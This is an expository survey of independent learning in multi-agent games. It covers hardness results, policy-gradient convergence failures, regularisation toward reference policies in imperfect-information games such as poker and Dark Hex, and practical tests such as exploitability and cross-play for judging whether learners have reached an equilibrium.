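In matrix games with any number of players, no-regret learners approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria on average. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that under standard computational assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do the same in general Markov games.

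An agent's regret here is the most it could have gained by using one alternative policy in every episode, with the other agents' policies unchanged. Low regret is much harder to achieve because the alternative may depend on earlier events in the episode. For example, suppose each episode is ten rounds of matching pennies, and Column shows only heads in odd episodes and only tails in even ones. Row's payoff averages zero if its choice depends only on the round number, but Row can win the last nine rounds of every episode by showing heads first, inferring Column's coin from the result and then copying it.

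For two players whose policies depend only on the current state, Foster and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep both players' regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, unless every problem in the class PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is among the hardest problems in PPAD, and most researchers believe no fast method exists. With three players, the result extends to history-dependent policies under a slightly stronger assumption. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes required grows exponentially with the number of players, which is proven without any such assumption.

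The difficulty remains even if a central computer is given the game and computes everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise independently. Some decentralised methods find coarse correlated equilibria efficiently, but their players need shared random numbers to choose which past policies to replay together.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) show in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that no independent algorithm can find accurate coarse correlated equilibria of discounted games in polynomial time, under the stronger assumption that the hardest PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. But they also give an independent algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial but much shorter than exponential.

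If a game lasts H steps and the players receive exact action values, the algorithm's error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 times as many episodes for H = 1, but 215,000 times as many for H = 5 and 22 billion times as many for H = 10. Discounting limits this growth because players can ignore rewards in the distant future. The guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies played during training, so it doesn't imply that the final policies are good.

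### Pure equilibria that repel learners

In games with continuous actions, policy gradient can fail to converge even to a pure equilibrium. In a linear-quadratic game, several players control one system, such as a vehicle with two motors. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and each player's penalty is quadratic in the state and its own actions. Each player uses a deterministic policy that multiplies the state by adjustable numbers called gains.

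*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so the learners can't settle anywhere else. But if the equilibrium is a saddle, learners that start at random points near it will almost surely not converge to it.

This is consistent with the result that strict equilibria attract learners in finite games. At a strict equilibrium of a finite game, the players' slopes push them towards the edge of the strategy space and hold them there. The equilibrium gains in a linear-quadratic game are not at an edge, and the slopes there are zero, so stability depends on the Jacobian, as it does for a mixed equilibrium.

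Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player games for each of many parameter settings. Between 0% and 25% of the games had a saddle equilibrium, depending on the setting. They ran policy gradient in two of these games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. The learners moved away and settled into a cycle around it. In one of the games, the most unstable deviation doubles about every 66 steps. The time average of the policies did not approach the equilibrium either.

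Zero-sum linear-quadratic games have no such saddles. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that a leader using natural policy gradient reaches the equilibrium when the players update in sequence, with the follower responding to the leader.

### Two speeds in a fighting game

Two-timescale learning has brought no clear benefit in a large game. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared it with plain independent PPO in Street Fighter II, where both players controlled the character Ryu and saw only screen images. The paper also tested three methods that train against a pool of past opponents. Fictitious self-play samples past opponents uniformly, PSRO samples them according to an equilibrium among the stored policies, and league training adds agents trained to exploit the others.

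The table gives each method's highest Elo rating, which measures playing strength, and the win rate of a new PPO agent trained to beat that method's best policy. In a symmetric game like this one, no opponent could win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy.

| Method | Training steps, millions (left / right player) | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
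| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

Two-timescale PPO was as exploitable as plain independent PPO, and its right-hand player was rated 245 points lower. League training produced much stronger players but used about 14 times as many steps, and exploiters still beat them 94% of the time. Human players also found simple ways to win, such as keeping a defensive posture and timing low kicks well.

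These results don't contradict the two-timescale theorem, which covers tables of probabilities, not neural networks that process images. Li and colleagues also trained on a game that wasn't zero-sum. To speed up learning, they rewarded each player with three times the damage it inflicted, minus the damage it took. If both players lost 10 points of health, each received a reward of 20 before scaling.

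### Guarantees by type of game

The table also includes Markov potential games, from the previous section.

| Game class | Algorithm | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based zero-sum | Both players best-respond, or both use policy iteration | Nothing; play can cycle |
| Turn-based zero-sum | One uses policy iteration, the other best-responds | Convergence to equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum | Policy gradient with one much smaller step size | The slow player's policies are near equilibrium on average |
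| Two-player zero-sum | Decentralised Q-learning with softmax | Values and average strategies end near equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum, with a bound on the time to reach any state | Zhang's regularised method | Both players' current policies converge to equilibrium |
| Markov potential | Independent policy gradient | An approximate equilibrium at some point in training |
| General-sum | Any polynomial-time method with independent randomisation | No general no-regret guarantee, under standard assumptions |
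| Discounted general-sum | Yorulmaz and colleagues' method | An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, as a mixture of past policies |
| General-sum linear-quadratic | Policy gradient | Nothing, even from a start near equilibrium |

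## Can independent learners find mixed equilibria in large games?

Most of those guarantees assume that players see the whole state and that learners store a separate table entry for every situation. Poker breaks both assumptions because players hide their cards and full-size versions have too many situations for a table, so learners need neural networks. Poker also requires mixing, since a player who bets only with strong cards lets the opponent know when to fold. The evidence for such games comes mostly from experiments, and it looks much more favorable to simple learners now than it did in 2016.

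### The early failures

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested learners on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information states. An information state contains everything the player about to move has seen and done so far. Their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), reduced exploitability to 0.06, while "common reinforcement learning methods diverged". They compared it with DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning, whose greedy policy can't mix actions.

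NFSP gives each player a separate agent with two networks. One is a DQN that learns a best response to the other agents' past behaviour. The other learns to imitate the agent's past best responses, so it represents their average. In 10% of games the agent plays its best response, with some exploration, and in the rest it plays the average. The second network trains only on examples from the best-response games.

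This also solves the averaging problem from the take-or-wait game in the previous section. The correct average weights each past policy by how often it reaches a situation. Only the waiting policy reaches the second round, so the average policy should always wait there. It then earns 0.5, the same as the two policies earned on average. NFSP gets these weights automatically, because a policy that rarely reaches a situation contributes few examples of it.

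The average has to cover the whole run. When Heinrich and Silver kept only a recent window of the agent's own actions, learning diverged.

NFSP learns only from the agent's own observations, actions and rewards, so it is an independent learner by the 1998 definition, though not an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Its average policy has low exploitability, but its best-response network is still greedy.

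Other researchers adapted different game-solving methods to neural networks. PSRO, which appeared in the fighting-game comparison, is one example. Another is ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR runs a no-regret learner at every information state, and the average of the resulting strategies approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Rudolph and colleagues point out practical drawbacks of these methods. Fictitious play and PSRO have to solve a reinforcement learning problem in each iteration. The most direct neural version of CFR divides its feedback by the probability of a sampled sequence of moves, which makes the feedback very noisy. For ten moves that each had a probability of one half, this would multiply the feedback by 1,024. None of these methods guarantees that the last iterate is good.

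### A pull towards a reference policy

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which does aim for a good last iterate. At each step the player's new policy is the π that maximises

Σ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected payoff, where qₜ(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. Maximizing this term alone would put all the probability on the best action.

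The second term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The temperature α sets the strength of the penalty. If ρ gives every action the same probability, this term has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

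The third term penalises distance from the current policy πₜ, so a small step size η means a small change. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) exp(η qₜ(a)) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

With two actions and a uniform reference, the log-odds L of the first action change according to

L ← (L + ηΔ)/(1 + αη)

where Δ is again the first action's lead in expected payoff. With α = 0 this is natural policy gradient, which circles outwards in matching pennies. A positive α shrinks L a little at every step.

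Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, Row's lead is approximately Column's log-odds C, and Column's lead is approximately −R, where R is Row's log-odds. The two updates are then

R ← (R + ηC)/(1 + αη)

C ← (C − ηR)/(1 + αη)

Each step multiplies the squared distance R² + C² by (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)². The numerator comes from the outward drift caused by following a tangent, and the denominator comes from the pull. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps when there is no pull (α = 0) and halves about every 139 steps when α = 0.1.

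Sokota and colleagues prove that this works in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. If η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff, the divergence from the resting point falls by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step. With a pull ten times weaker, the guarantee therefore requires steps ten times smaller, and the guaranteed convergence takes about a hundred times as long.

Each player's update uses only the values of its own actions, so independent learners can run it. But the theorem assumes those values are exact. For games with several moves, the theorem covers policies that assign weights to whole sequences of a player's actions. Deep learners usually apply the update separately at each information state, and the evidence that this converges is experimental.

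### The bias that the pull leaves

As with softmax Q-learners, the resting point differs from the Nash equilibrium unless that equilibrium is uniform. The following game has an asymmetric one.

| | Column: action 1 | Column: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: action 1** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: action 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column play action 1. Row is indifferent when 4q = 1 − q, so q = 0.2, and Column is indifferent when p = 0.5. The game isn't zero-sum, so the MMD theorem doesn't cover it. With small steps, however, MMD follows the same equation as the softmax learners that Kianercy and Galstyan analysed, which converge in every two-by-two game. The resting point satisfies

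ln(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 1)/α

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2p)/α

| Temperature α | Row plays action 1 | Column plays action 1 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 39% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 21% | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 20.0% | 0.0015 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 0 |

At low temperatures, Row is further from equilibrium than Column, even though Row's equilibrium strategy is uniform. The pull draws Column towards an even split, so Column stays near 20% only if action 2 earns it more than action 1. That requires Row to play action 1 more than half the time.

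A designer can reduce the bias by lowering α during training, which slows convergence, or by moving the reference ρ closer to the equilibrium. The pull toward ρ would cause no bias if ρ were the equilibrium.

### Seven thousand training runs

MMD raises expected payoff, keeps the policy random and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO with an entropy bonus does the same three things, so they hypothesised that properly tuned ordinary policy gradient methods would match or beat the specialised ones. To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five two-player zero-sum games with millions of information states each.

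| Game | Information states | First player's expected payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Liar's Dice, players bid on how many dice show a given face, without seeing the other player's dice. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the dark and phantom games, players can't see their opponent's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell has to choose another in the standard version, but loses the turn in the abrupt version.

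The equilibrium payoffs show which board games require mixing. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and these games have no dice or cards, so two deterministic players would get the same result every time. A pure equilibrium would therefore have a payoff of −1, 0 or 1. The equilibrium payoffs of Abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe fall between these numbers, so these games have no pure equilibrium. In ordinary Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, which makes the game a poor test of mixing.

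The comparison covered NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a PPO variant that trains its policy and value estimates in separate phases. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, regularises towards a reference policy that it replaces periodically.

Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm the same tuning budget of 50 configurations, or 350 in total, and tested them in all five games. They created each configuration by multiplying most of the default settings by random powers of two, between one eighth and eight. Each configuration ran for ten million steps with three random seeds, making 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five configurations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the top configuration in a large search has usually scored well partly by luck.

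None of the specialised methods outperformed PPO, PPG and MMD, which did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO almost never was. In the four board games, the median PSRO configuration had an exploitability of at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

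The runs also fit their suggestion that earlier researchers had given PPO too small an entropy bonus. On average, entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability, while the defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Patwa's first Big 2 agent had no entropy bonus.

The paper does not claim to have proved its hypothesis. Four of its five games are similar, and it tests only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist. Other settings might suit those algorithms better. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after ten million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training.

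### How close does independent PPO get?

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, give exact exploitability figures for independent PPO in three of these games. They trained it for 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games each, with a pull towards the uniform policy, and halved the weight of that pull over training. The first four rows of the table are for independent PPO, and the last row is for their own method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), at its best weight.

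| Starting weight of the pull | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| VRPO, 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

Exploitability is lowest at a moderate weight, as one would expect if a low weight lets the policies drift and a high one biases them. In Abrupt Dark Hex, which has no draws, a score of 0.11 means a perfect exploiter who plays each side half the time would win 55.5% of games. A policy with that score is far better than a deterministic one that always loses to the right reply, but it isn't an equilibrium. The best tabular solvers that Rudolph and colleagues ran reached about 0.0006 in the same game after 512 iterations. These solvers use the rules to work through the whole game, which an independent learner can't do.

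Part of the remaining error comes from the randomness of equilibrium play. Suppose Row shows heads in matching pennies and Column tosses a fair coin. Row's two actions are equally good, so the true advantage of heads is zero. But PPO's usual estimator, generalised advantage estimation, adds up later surprises, including the result of Column's toss. If those surprises aren't discounted, the estimate is +1 or −1, even when the critic values every position correctly.

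If Column shows heads 51% of the time, the advantage of heads for a Row at 50–50 is 0.02, while a single estimate of it has a standard deviation of about 1. Row needs to average roughly 2,500 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the advantage. In most single-agent problems this noise fades as the policy becomes deterministic, but it persists at a mixed equilibrium because the policy stays random.

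VRPO reduces the noise with a critic that estimates the value of each action separately and averages over the actions that players might have taken. With shared settings, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of independent PPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG. When each method used the best of the four weights, VRPO's exploitability was lower than independent PPO's by 22% in Abrupt Dark Hex, 15% in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3% in Liar's Dice, where the margins of error overlap.

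Independent learners can't use this improvement in its current form, because VRPO's critic is centralised. During training, it uses both players' private information and action probabilities. An independent learner could average over its own future actions, but not over the opponent's, because it doesn't have access to their probabilities. The better critic also doesn't replace regularisation. With a regularisation weight of 0.02, VRPO was more exploitable than independent PPO in all three games.

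Fan and Farina also tested VRPO in two games too large for exploitability to be computed exactly. It beat the previous best program in Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game, and had a small positive result against a strong poker program, though that result was within two standard errors of zero. These results provide little evidence about mixing. For the Dou Dizhu matches, Fan and Farina made the policy deterministic by always choosing its most probable action, which can work well against an opponent that doesn't adapt.

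### References that move

A uniform reference also pulls the policy towards bad actions. Suppose three good actions earn the same and every other action earns 0.5 less. At α = 0.1, a regularised policy plays each bad action about 0.7% as often as a good one. It therefore plays bad actions 0.2% of the time if there is only one, but 18% of the time if there are 97.

Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace the uniform reference with a moving average of the policy network's own weights:

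θ_ref ← (1 − τ) θ_ref + τ θ

where θ holds the current weights and τ is a small step size. As the policy abandons a bad action, the reference gradually does too. It still remembers actions that the policy has played recently, so it slows any rush towards a single one.

They compared it with PPO and a uniform reference in three small games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. They also made two harder versions of each game. The forfeit version adds an action that is worse than any normal result. In the control version, a player has to walk across a grid to carry out each choice and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. In control rock-paper-scissors, the player has four moves to reach a square four steps away, so one wrong move causes a forfeit.

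The table gives exploitability averaged over 24 runs. Under the linear and power-law schedules, the pull toward uniform play could weaken during training. Values can be compared within a row but not between games, because the games have different payoffs.

| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | Moving average: current policy | Moving average: reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
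| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Forfeit Goofspiel | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Forfeit Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Control rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Control Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Control Kuhn poker | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

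In biased rock-paper-scissors, the differences could be due to chance. In the other eight games, at least one of the moving-average policies was significantly less exploitable than both uniform versions. Control rock-paper-scissors also shows how a fading pull can produce a pure strategy. While the pull was strong, the policy kept forfeiting. By the time the pull was weak enough for the policy to cross the grid reliably, it was too weak to encourage mixing, and the policy settled near a single action.

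Exploration remains a problem in longer games even with a better reference. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions recorded in skilled play, so that agents meet the important decisions before they can reach them unaided. This lowered exploitability with a fixed amount of computation, but it can change the equilibrium. For example, if opponents hold strong cards in 80% of the recorded positions but only 50% of normal ones, the agent may learn to fold too often. Telling the agent which kind of start it was given reduces this bias. Independent learners can use the method only if someone can reset the whole game, including its hidden parts.

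*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a fixed reference, as in MMD, with two moving ones. R-NaD copies the current policy into the reference at regular intervals, while GARIP uses the policy's running average. When the policy stops changing, its running average eventually converges to it and the pull toward the reference disappears, leaving no lasting bias. The figures below are NashConv, which is twice the exploitability used above, and come from runs with default settings that did not weaken the pull over time.

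| Game | Fixed reference (MMD) | Periodic copy (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Random game, 10×10 actions | 0.121 | 0.094 | 0.003 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.076 |
| Leduc poker | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.074 |

The fixed reference does as well as the others in matching pennies, where it is the equilibrium, and much worse elsewhere. The gap between the two moving references is less informative, because Savcı didn't tune R-NaD for poker. In the matrix games, the two performed equally well when each used its best settings.

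A moving reference can also fail if it lags too far behind, because it then pulls the policy back towards outdated play. A copy of the policy replaced every 200 steps is 100 steps old on average but gets as old as 200, whereas a running average that moves 1% of the way to the current policy each step has a steady lag of about 100. In the Coin Game, a small grid world, 10 of 40 runs with the periodic copy ended in a highly exploitable policy, compared with none of 40 with the running average. Over the full range of settings, however, the failure rates were statistically indistinguishable, at 32% for the copy and 25% for the average.

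Savcı proves that GARIP converges in matrix games only when it starts near a fully mixed equilibrium. In larger games, when the pull toward the average policy was too strong, the policy and its average sometimes converged to the same non-equilibrium policy. Regularisation also doesn't always help. In Animal Shogi, a small board game with no hidden information, unregularised self-play improved steadily and ended up harder to exploit than any regularised method.

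### From shared networks to separate learners

Rudolph and colleagues trained one network to play both seats with PPO, PPG and MMD. Maidment and colleagues did the same with PPO, as did Lanier and colleagues. Savcı's deep-learning tests also used a shared network. NFSP is the clearest example of separate learners. Fan and Farina's independent PPO may be another, since their equations give each player its own parameters. But their network also takes a player label as input, which would allow both seats to share it.

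In these games, two separate tables would learn exactly what one shared table learns, because each information state belongs to one seat. The mechanism behind MMD therefore doesn't depend on self-play. With a shared network, however, training on one seat's experience also changes how the other seat plays, and the network learns from twice as many decisions as each separate network would.

Sharing one network between seats may have given PPO an advantage over NFSP and PSRO in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, because those agents had a separate network for each seat. Sharing can't explain the whole ranking, since R-NaD and ESCHER also shared a network and did no better. One could test its effect directly by training the same tuned PPO with one network and with two.

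Separate learners may also use different amounts of regularisation. In matching pennies, regularising one player is enough for play to converge near the equilibrium if the steps are small, although it takes about twice as long. In the asymmetric game, where play settles depends on which player is regularised. If only Row is, the pair settles exactly at the Nash equilibrium, because Row's equilibrium strategy is uniform. If only Column is, Row still ends up at about 57% when α = 0.1.

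## How can one tell whether a run has found an equilibrium?

A run can only be judged against the correct equilibrium, and published work sometimes gets the equilibrium wrong. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) ran independent Q-learners in the asymmetric game above, which it calls Ochs' game, and in six other two-by-two games. The aim was to compare standard learners with simulated humans who feel losses more strongly than gains. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and exploration that fell from 30% towards 1%.

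In a game called Crawford's Counterexample, two standard learners ended on pure strategies. Waldner and colleagues count this as missing a mixed equilibrium at (½, ½), where the two numbers are the probabilities that Row and Column play their first action. They suggest that noise in the learning process may be to blame. But these are the payoffs they print:

| | Column: action 1 | Column: action 2 |
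|---|---|---|
| **Row: action 1** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: action 2** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Row earns more from action 1 whatever Column does (2 rather than 0, or 0 rather than −1). Column earns more from action 2 whatever Row does (0 rather than −2, or 1 rather than 0). The only equilibrium is therefore pure, with Row playing action 1 and Column playing action 2. At (½, ½), where both players mix evenly, either player could gain 0.75 by switching to its better action.

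A pure outcome is therefore not evidence of failure. The learners succeeded if they ended on that pair of actions and failed otherwise. Noise isn't needed to explain pure play either, because each player's better action is ahead by at least 1 whatever the opponent does. The simulated humans also played pure strategies. Waldner and colleagues take this as confirmation that such players have no equilibrium here, but the version of prospect theory they use also favours an action that is better in every case.

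The minus sign in the last cell could be a misprint. With payoffs of 1 and −1 there, the only equilibrium would be mixed, and a run that ended in pure strategies would have failed to find it. But that equilibrium would be at (⅓, ⅓), so the printed (½, ½) would still be wrong.

The equilibrium printed for Ochs' game, (0.2, 0.5), reverses the paper's own order and should be (0.5, 0.2). Some pairs of players that remembered the last two rounds settled near the correct values, and anyone comparing them with the printed equilibrium would wrongly count them as failures.

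### An even split that may not be an equilibrium

In one version of Stag Hunt, two players earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player earns 0 and the other earns 2. Two standard learners without memory settled on hare, a strict equilibrium but the worse of the two pure ones. Learners that remembered two rounds ended up choosing each action with probability near ½, and their value estimates for the two actions were equal.

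That is the mixed equilibrium of the one-round game, but it is a saddle, which gradient learners would leave. The even split may instead come from the way the agents break ties. When an agent's two estimates are within 0.1 of each other, it chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1.3, which gives the better action a probability of at most 52%. Two learners with nearly equal estimates would therefore split about evenly in any game. (The text applies this rule to all agents, although the pseudocode includes it only for the simulated humans that learn.)

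Several pairs also reached an even split in the repeated battle of the sexes, where the one-round mixed equilibrium is (⅗, ⅖). Raising the payoff for hunting stag together from 3 to 5 could separate the two explanations in Stag Hunt. The mixed equilibrium would move to (¼, ¼), so learners that still split evenly would not be playing it.

### Six tests

Most of these tests require someone to save the policies and switch off learning.

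| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the game | The exact distance from equilibrium | Mistakes in the payoffs |
| Train a new best response | A profitable change of policy | Changes that the new learner doesn't find |
| Compare the last policies with the time average | Circling around an equilibrium | Failures in which the policies don't move |
| Plot action frequencies over time | Cycles and alternation | Cycles longer than the run |
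| Pair agents from different runs | Dependence on a particular partner | Mistakes that every run makes |
| Check for trends before using statistics | False signs that agents influence each other | Steady play that isn't an equilibrium |

### Solving the game

The software library OpenSpiel can compute exploitability exactly for small games. For the five larger games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, their tools do so in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. *NashPG* (2025), which proposes a regularised policy gradient method, uses both. For the larger games, this means querying the trained network at every information state, storing its outputs in a table and computing the best response to that table.

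Computing an exact best response soon becomes impossible as games get larger. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) describes it as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰.

The solver must also use the same payoffs as the training code. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, studied two bidders competing to take over a company and wrote an automated test to check that the solver and the game code gave the same expected profits. A similar test would show whether the printed payoffs of Crawford's Counterexample match those the learners received.

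A low score in a small game is limited evidence about large games. Rudolph and colleagues point out that a learner in a small game has to find precise probabilities for a few situations it revisits constantly, whereas in a large game it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen.

### Training a new best response

If the game is too large to solve, one can freeze all the policies but one and train a new agent in the remaining seat. If the new agent earns more than the policy it replaced, the original policies were not an equilibrium. If it doesn't, they may be an equilibrium, or the new agent may have failed to find a better policy. The measured gain is therefore a lower bound on the gain from a best response.

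Timbers and colleagues tested how tight this bound is, using an agent that combines a neural network with search. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the agent achieved between 86% and 97% of the possible gain. They also tested it in a much larger poker game against simple strategies with known weaknesses, where it achieved 99% of the possible gain against random play but only 69% against a player who always calls.

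Their chess results show how the test can fail completely. The new agent learned to beat a version of the chess program AlphaZero from early in AlphaZero's training, but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think the agent never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. Those versions could be beaten, since even the final network, playing without search, couldn't beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish.

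One can measure an exploiter's reliability by testing it on policies of known exploitability. Naboulsi made such policies by mixing an equilibrium strategy with random play.

| True exploitability | Exploiter's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 |

The estimates were reliable down to about 0.04 when each bidder received one piece of private information, but only down to about 0.10 when each received three. Naboulsi then used the method on a game with eight pieces per bidder, which is too large to solve. The exploiter found no gain against PPO, but it found gains of 0.999 against random bidding and 0.071 against a naive bidding rule, which shows that it was working. It could still have missed a small weakness in PPO, and Naboulsi doesn't treat the zero as proof of equilibrium.

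Using several exploiters tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training one with REINFORCE and another with PPO, adding a third that looks one step ahead, and reporting the largest gain. When an exact best response is available, it takes far less time to compute. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds for a learned best response and 30 microseconds for the exact one.

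Matches between trained agents are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic agent that was slightly more exploitable than random play. A near-equilibrium opponent won only 0.72 per game against it, while a best response would have won about 2.4. The gap arises because equilibrium strategies protect a player from losing but aren't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

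### Last policies and averages

In one of Naboulsi's auctions, PPO's final policies had an average exploitability of 0.052 across three runs, while the time average of the policies over the second half of training had an exploitability of 0.021. A gap like this suggests that the policies were still circling the equilibrium. If both figures are high, something besides circling is keeping the policies from equilibrium.

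This comparison is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where theory gives a reason to expect good averages.

With a large network, it may be impossible to average the policies. Naboulsi averaged the network's weights instead and got an exploitability of 0.026 in the same auction, close to the 0.021 from averaging policies. The two results may not be as close in other settings, because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

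### Watching the actions over time

A plot shows cycles only if it averages over less than one cycle. In the earlier matching pennies example, one lap around the equilibrium took 157 steps, and Row's probability of heads moved between about 39% and 61%. An average over 157 rounds would stay at roughly 50%. An average over 20 rounds would follow the movement, but its sampling error is about 11 percentage points, as large as the swing to either side of 50%. Recording the policy's probabilities directly is better.

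A plot of joint actions can reveal more than separate plots for each player, such as whether a couple are alternating between opera and football or each tossing a coin. Waldner and colleagues summarise play over the last 5,000 steps, so some of the even splits among players with memory could be alternation.

A flat plot shows only that play has settled, as it would if both players in matching pennies always showed heads.

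### Pairing agents from different runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated an experiment several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance events. They paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. If D is the average return of agents that trained together and O that of agents from different runs, the loss is (D − O)/D. They call this effect joint-policy correlation.

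The agents were fully independent, with separate networks, and each saw only part of a grid world. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In gathering, players collect apples. In pathfind, both players are rewarded when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
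| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The returns printed for the middle map imply a loss of 60.7%, so one of the three figures in that row must be slightly wrong.) The loss grew on larger maps, where players saw a smaller share of the grid. Lanctot and colleagues presume that it nearly disappeared in the last two games because those games require little coordination. More recently, in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five runs did about as well with strangers as with their training partners.

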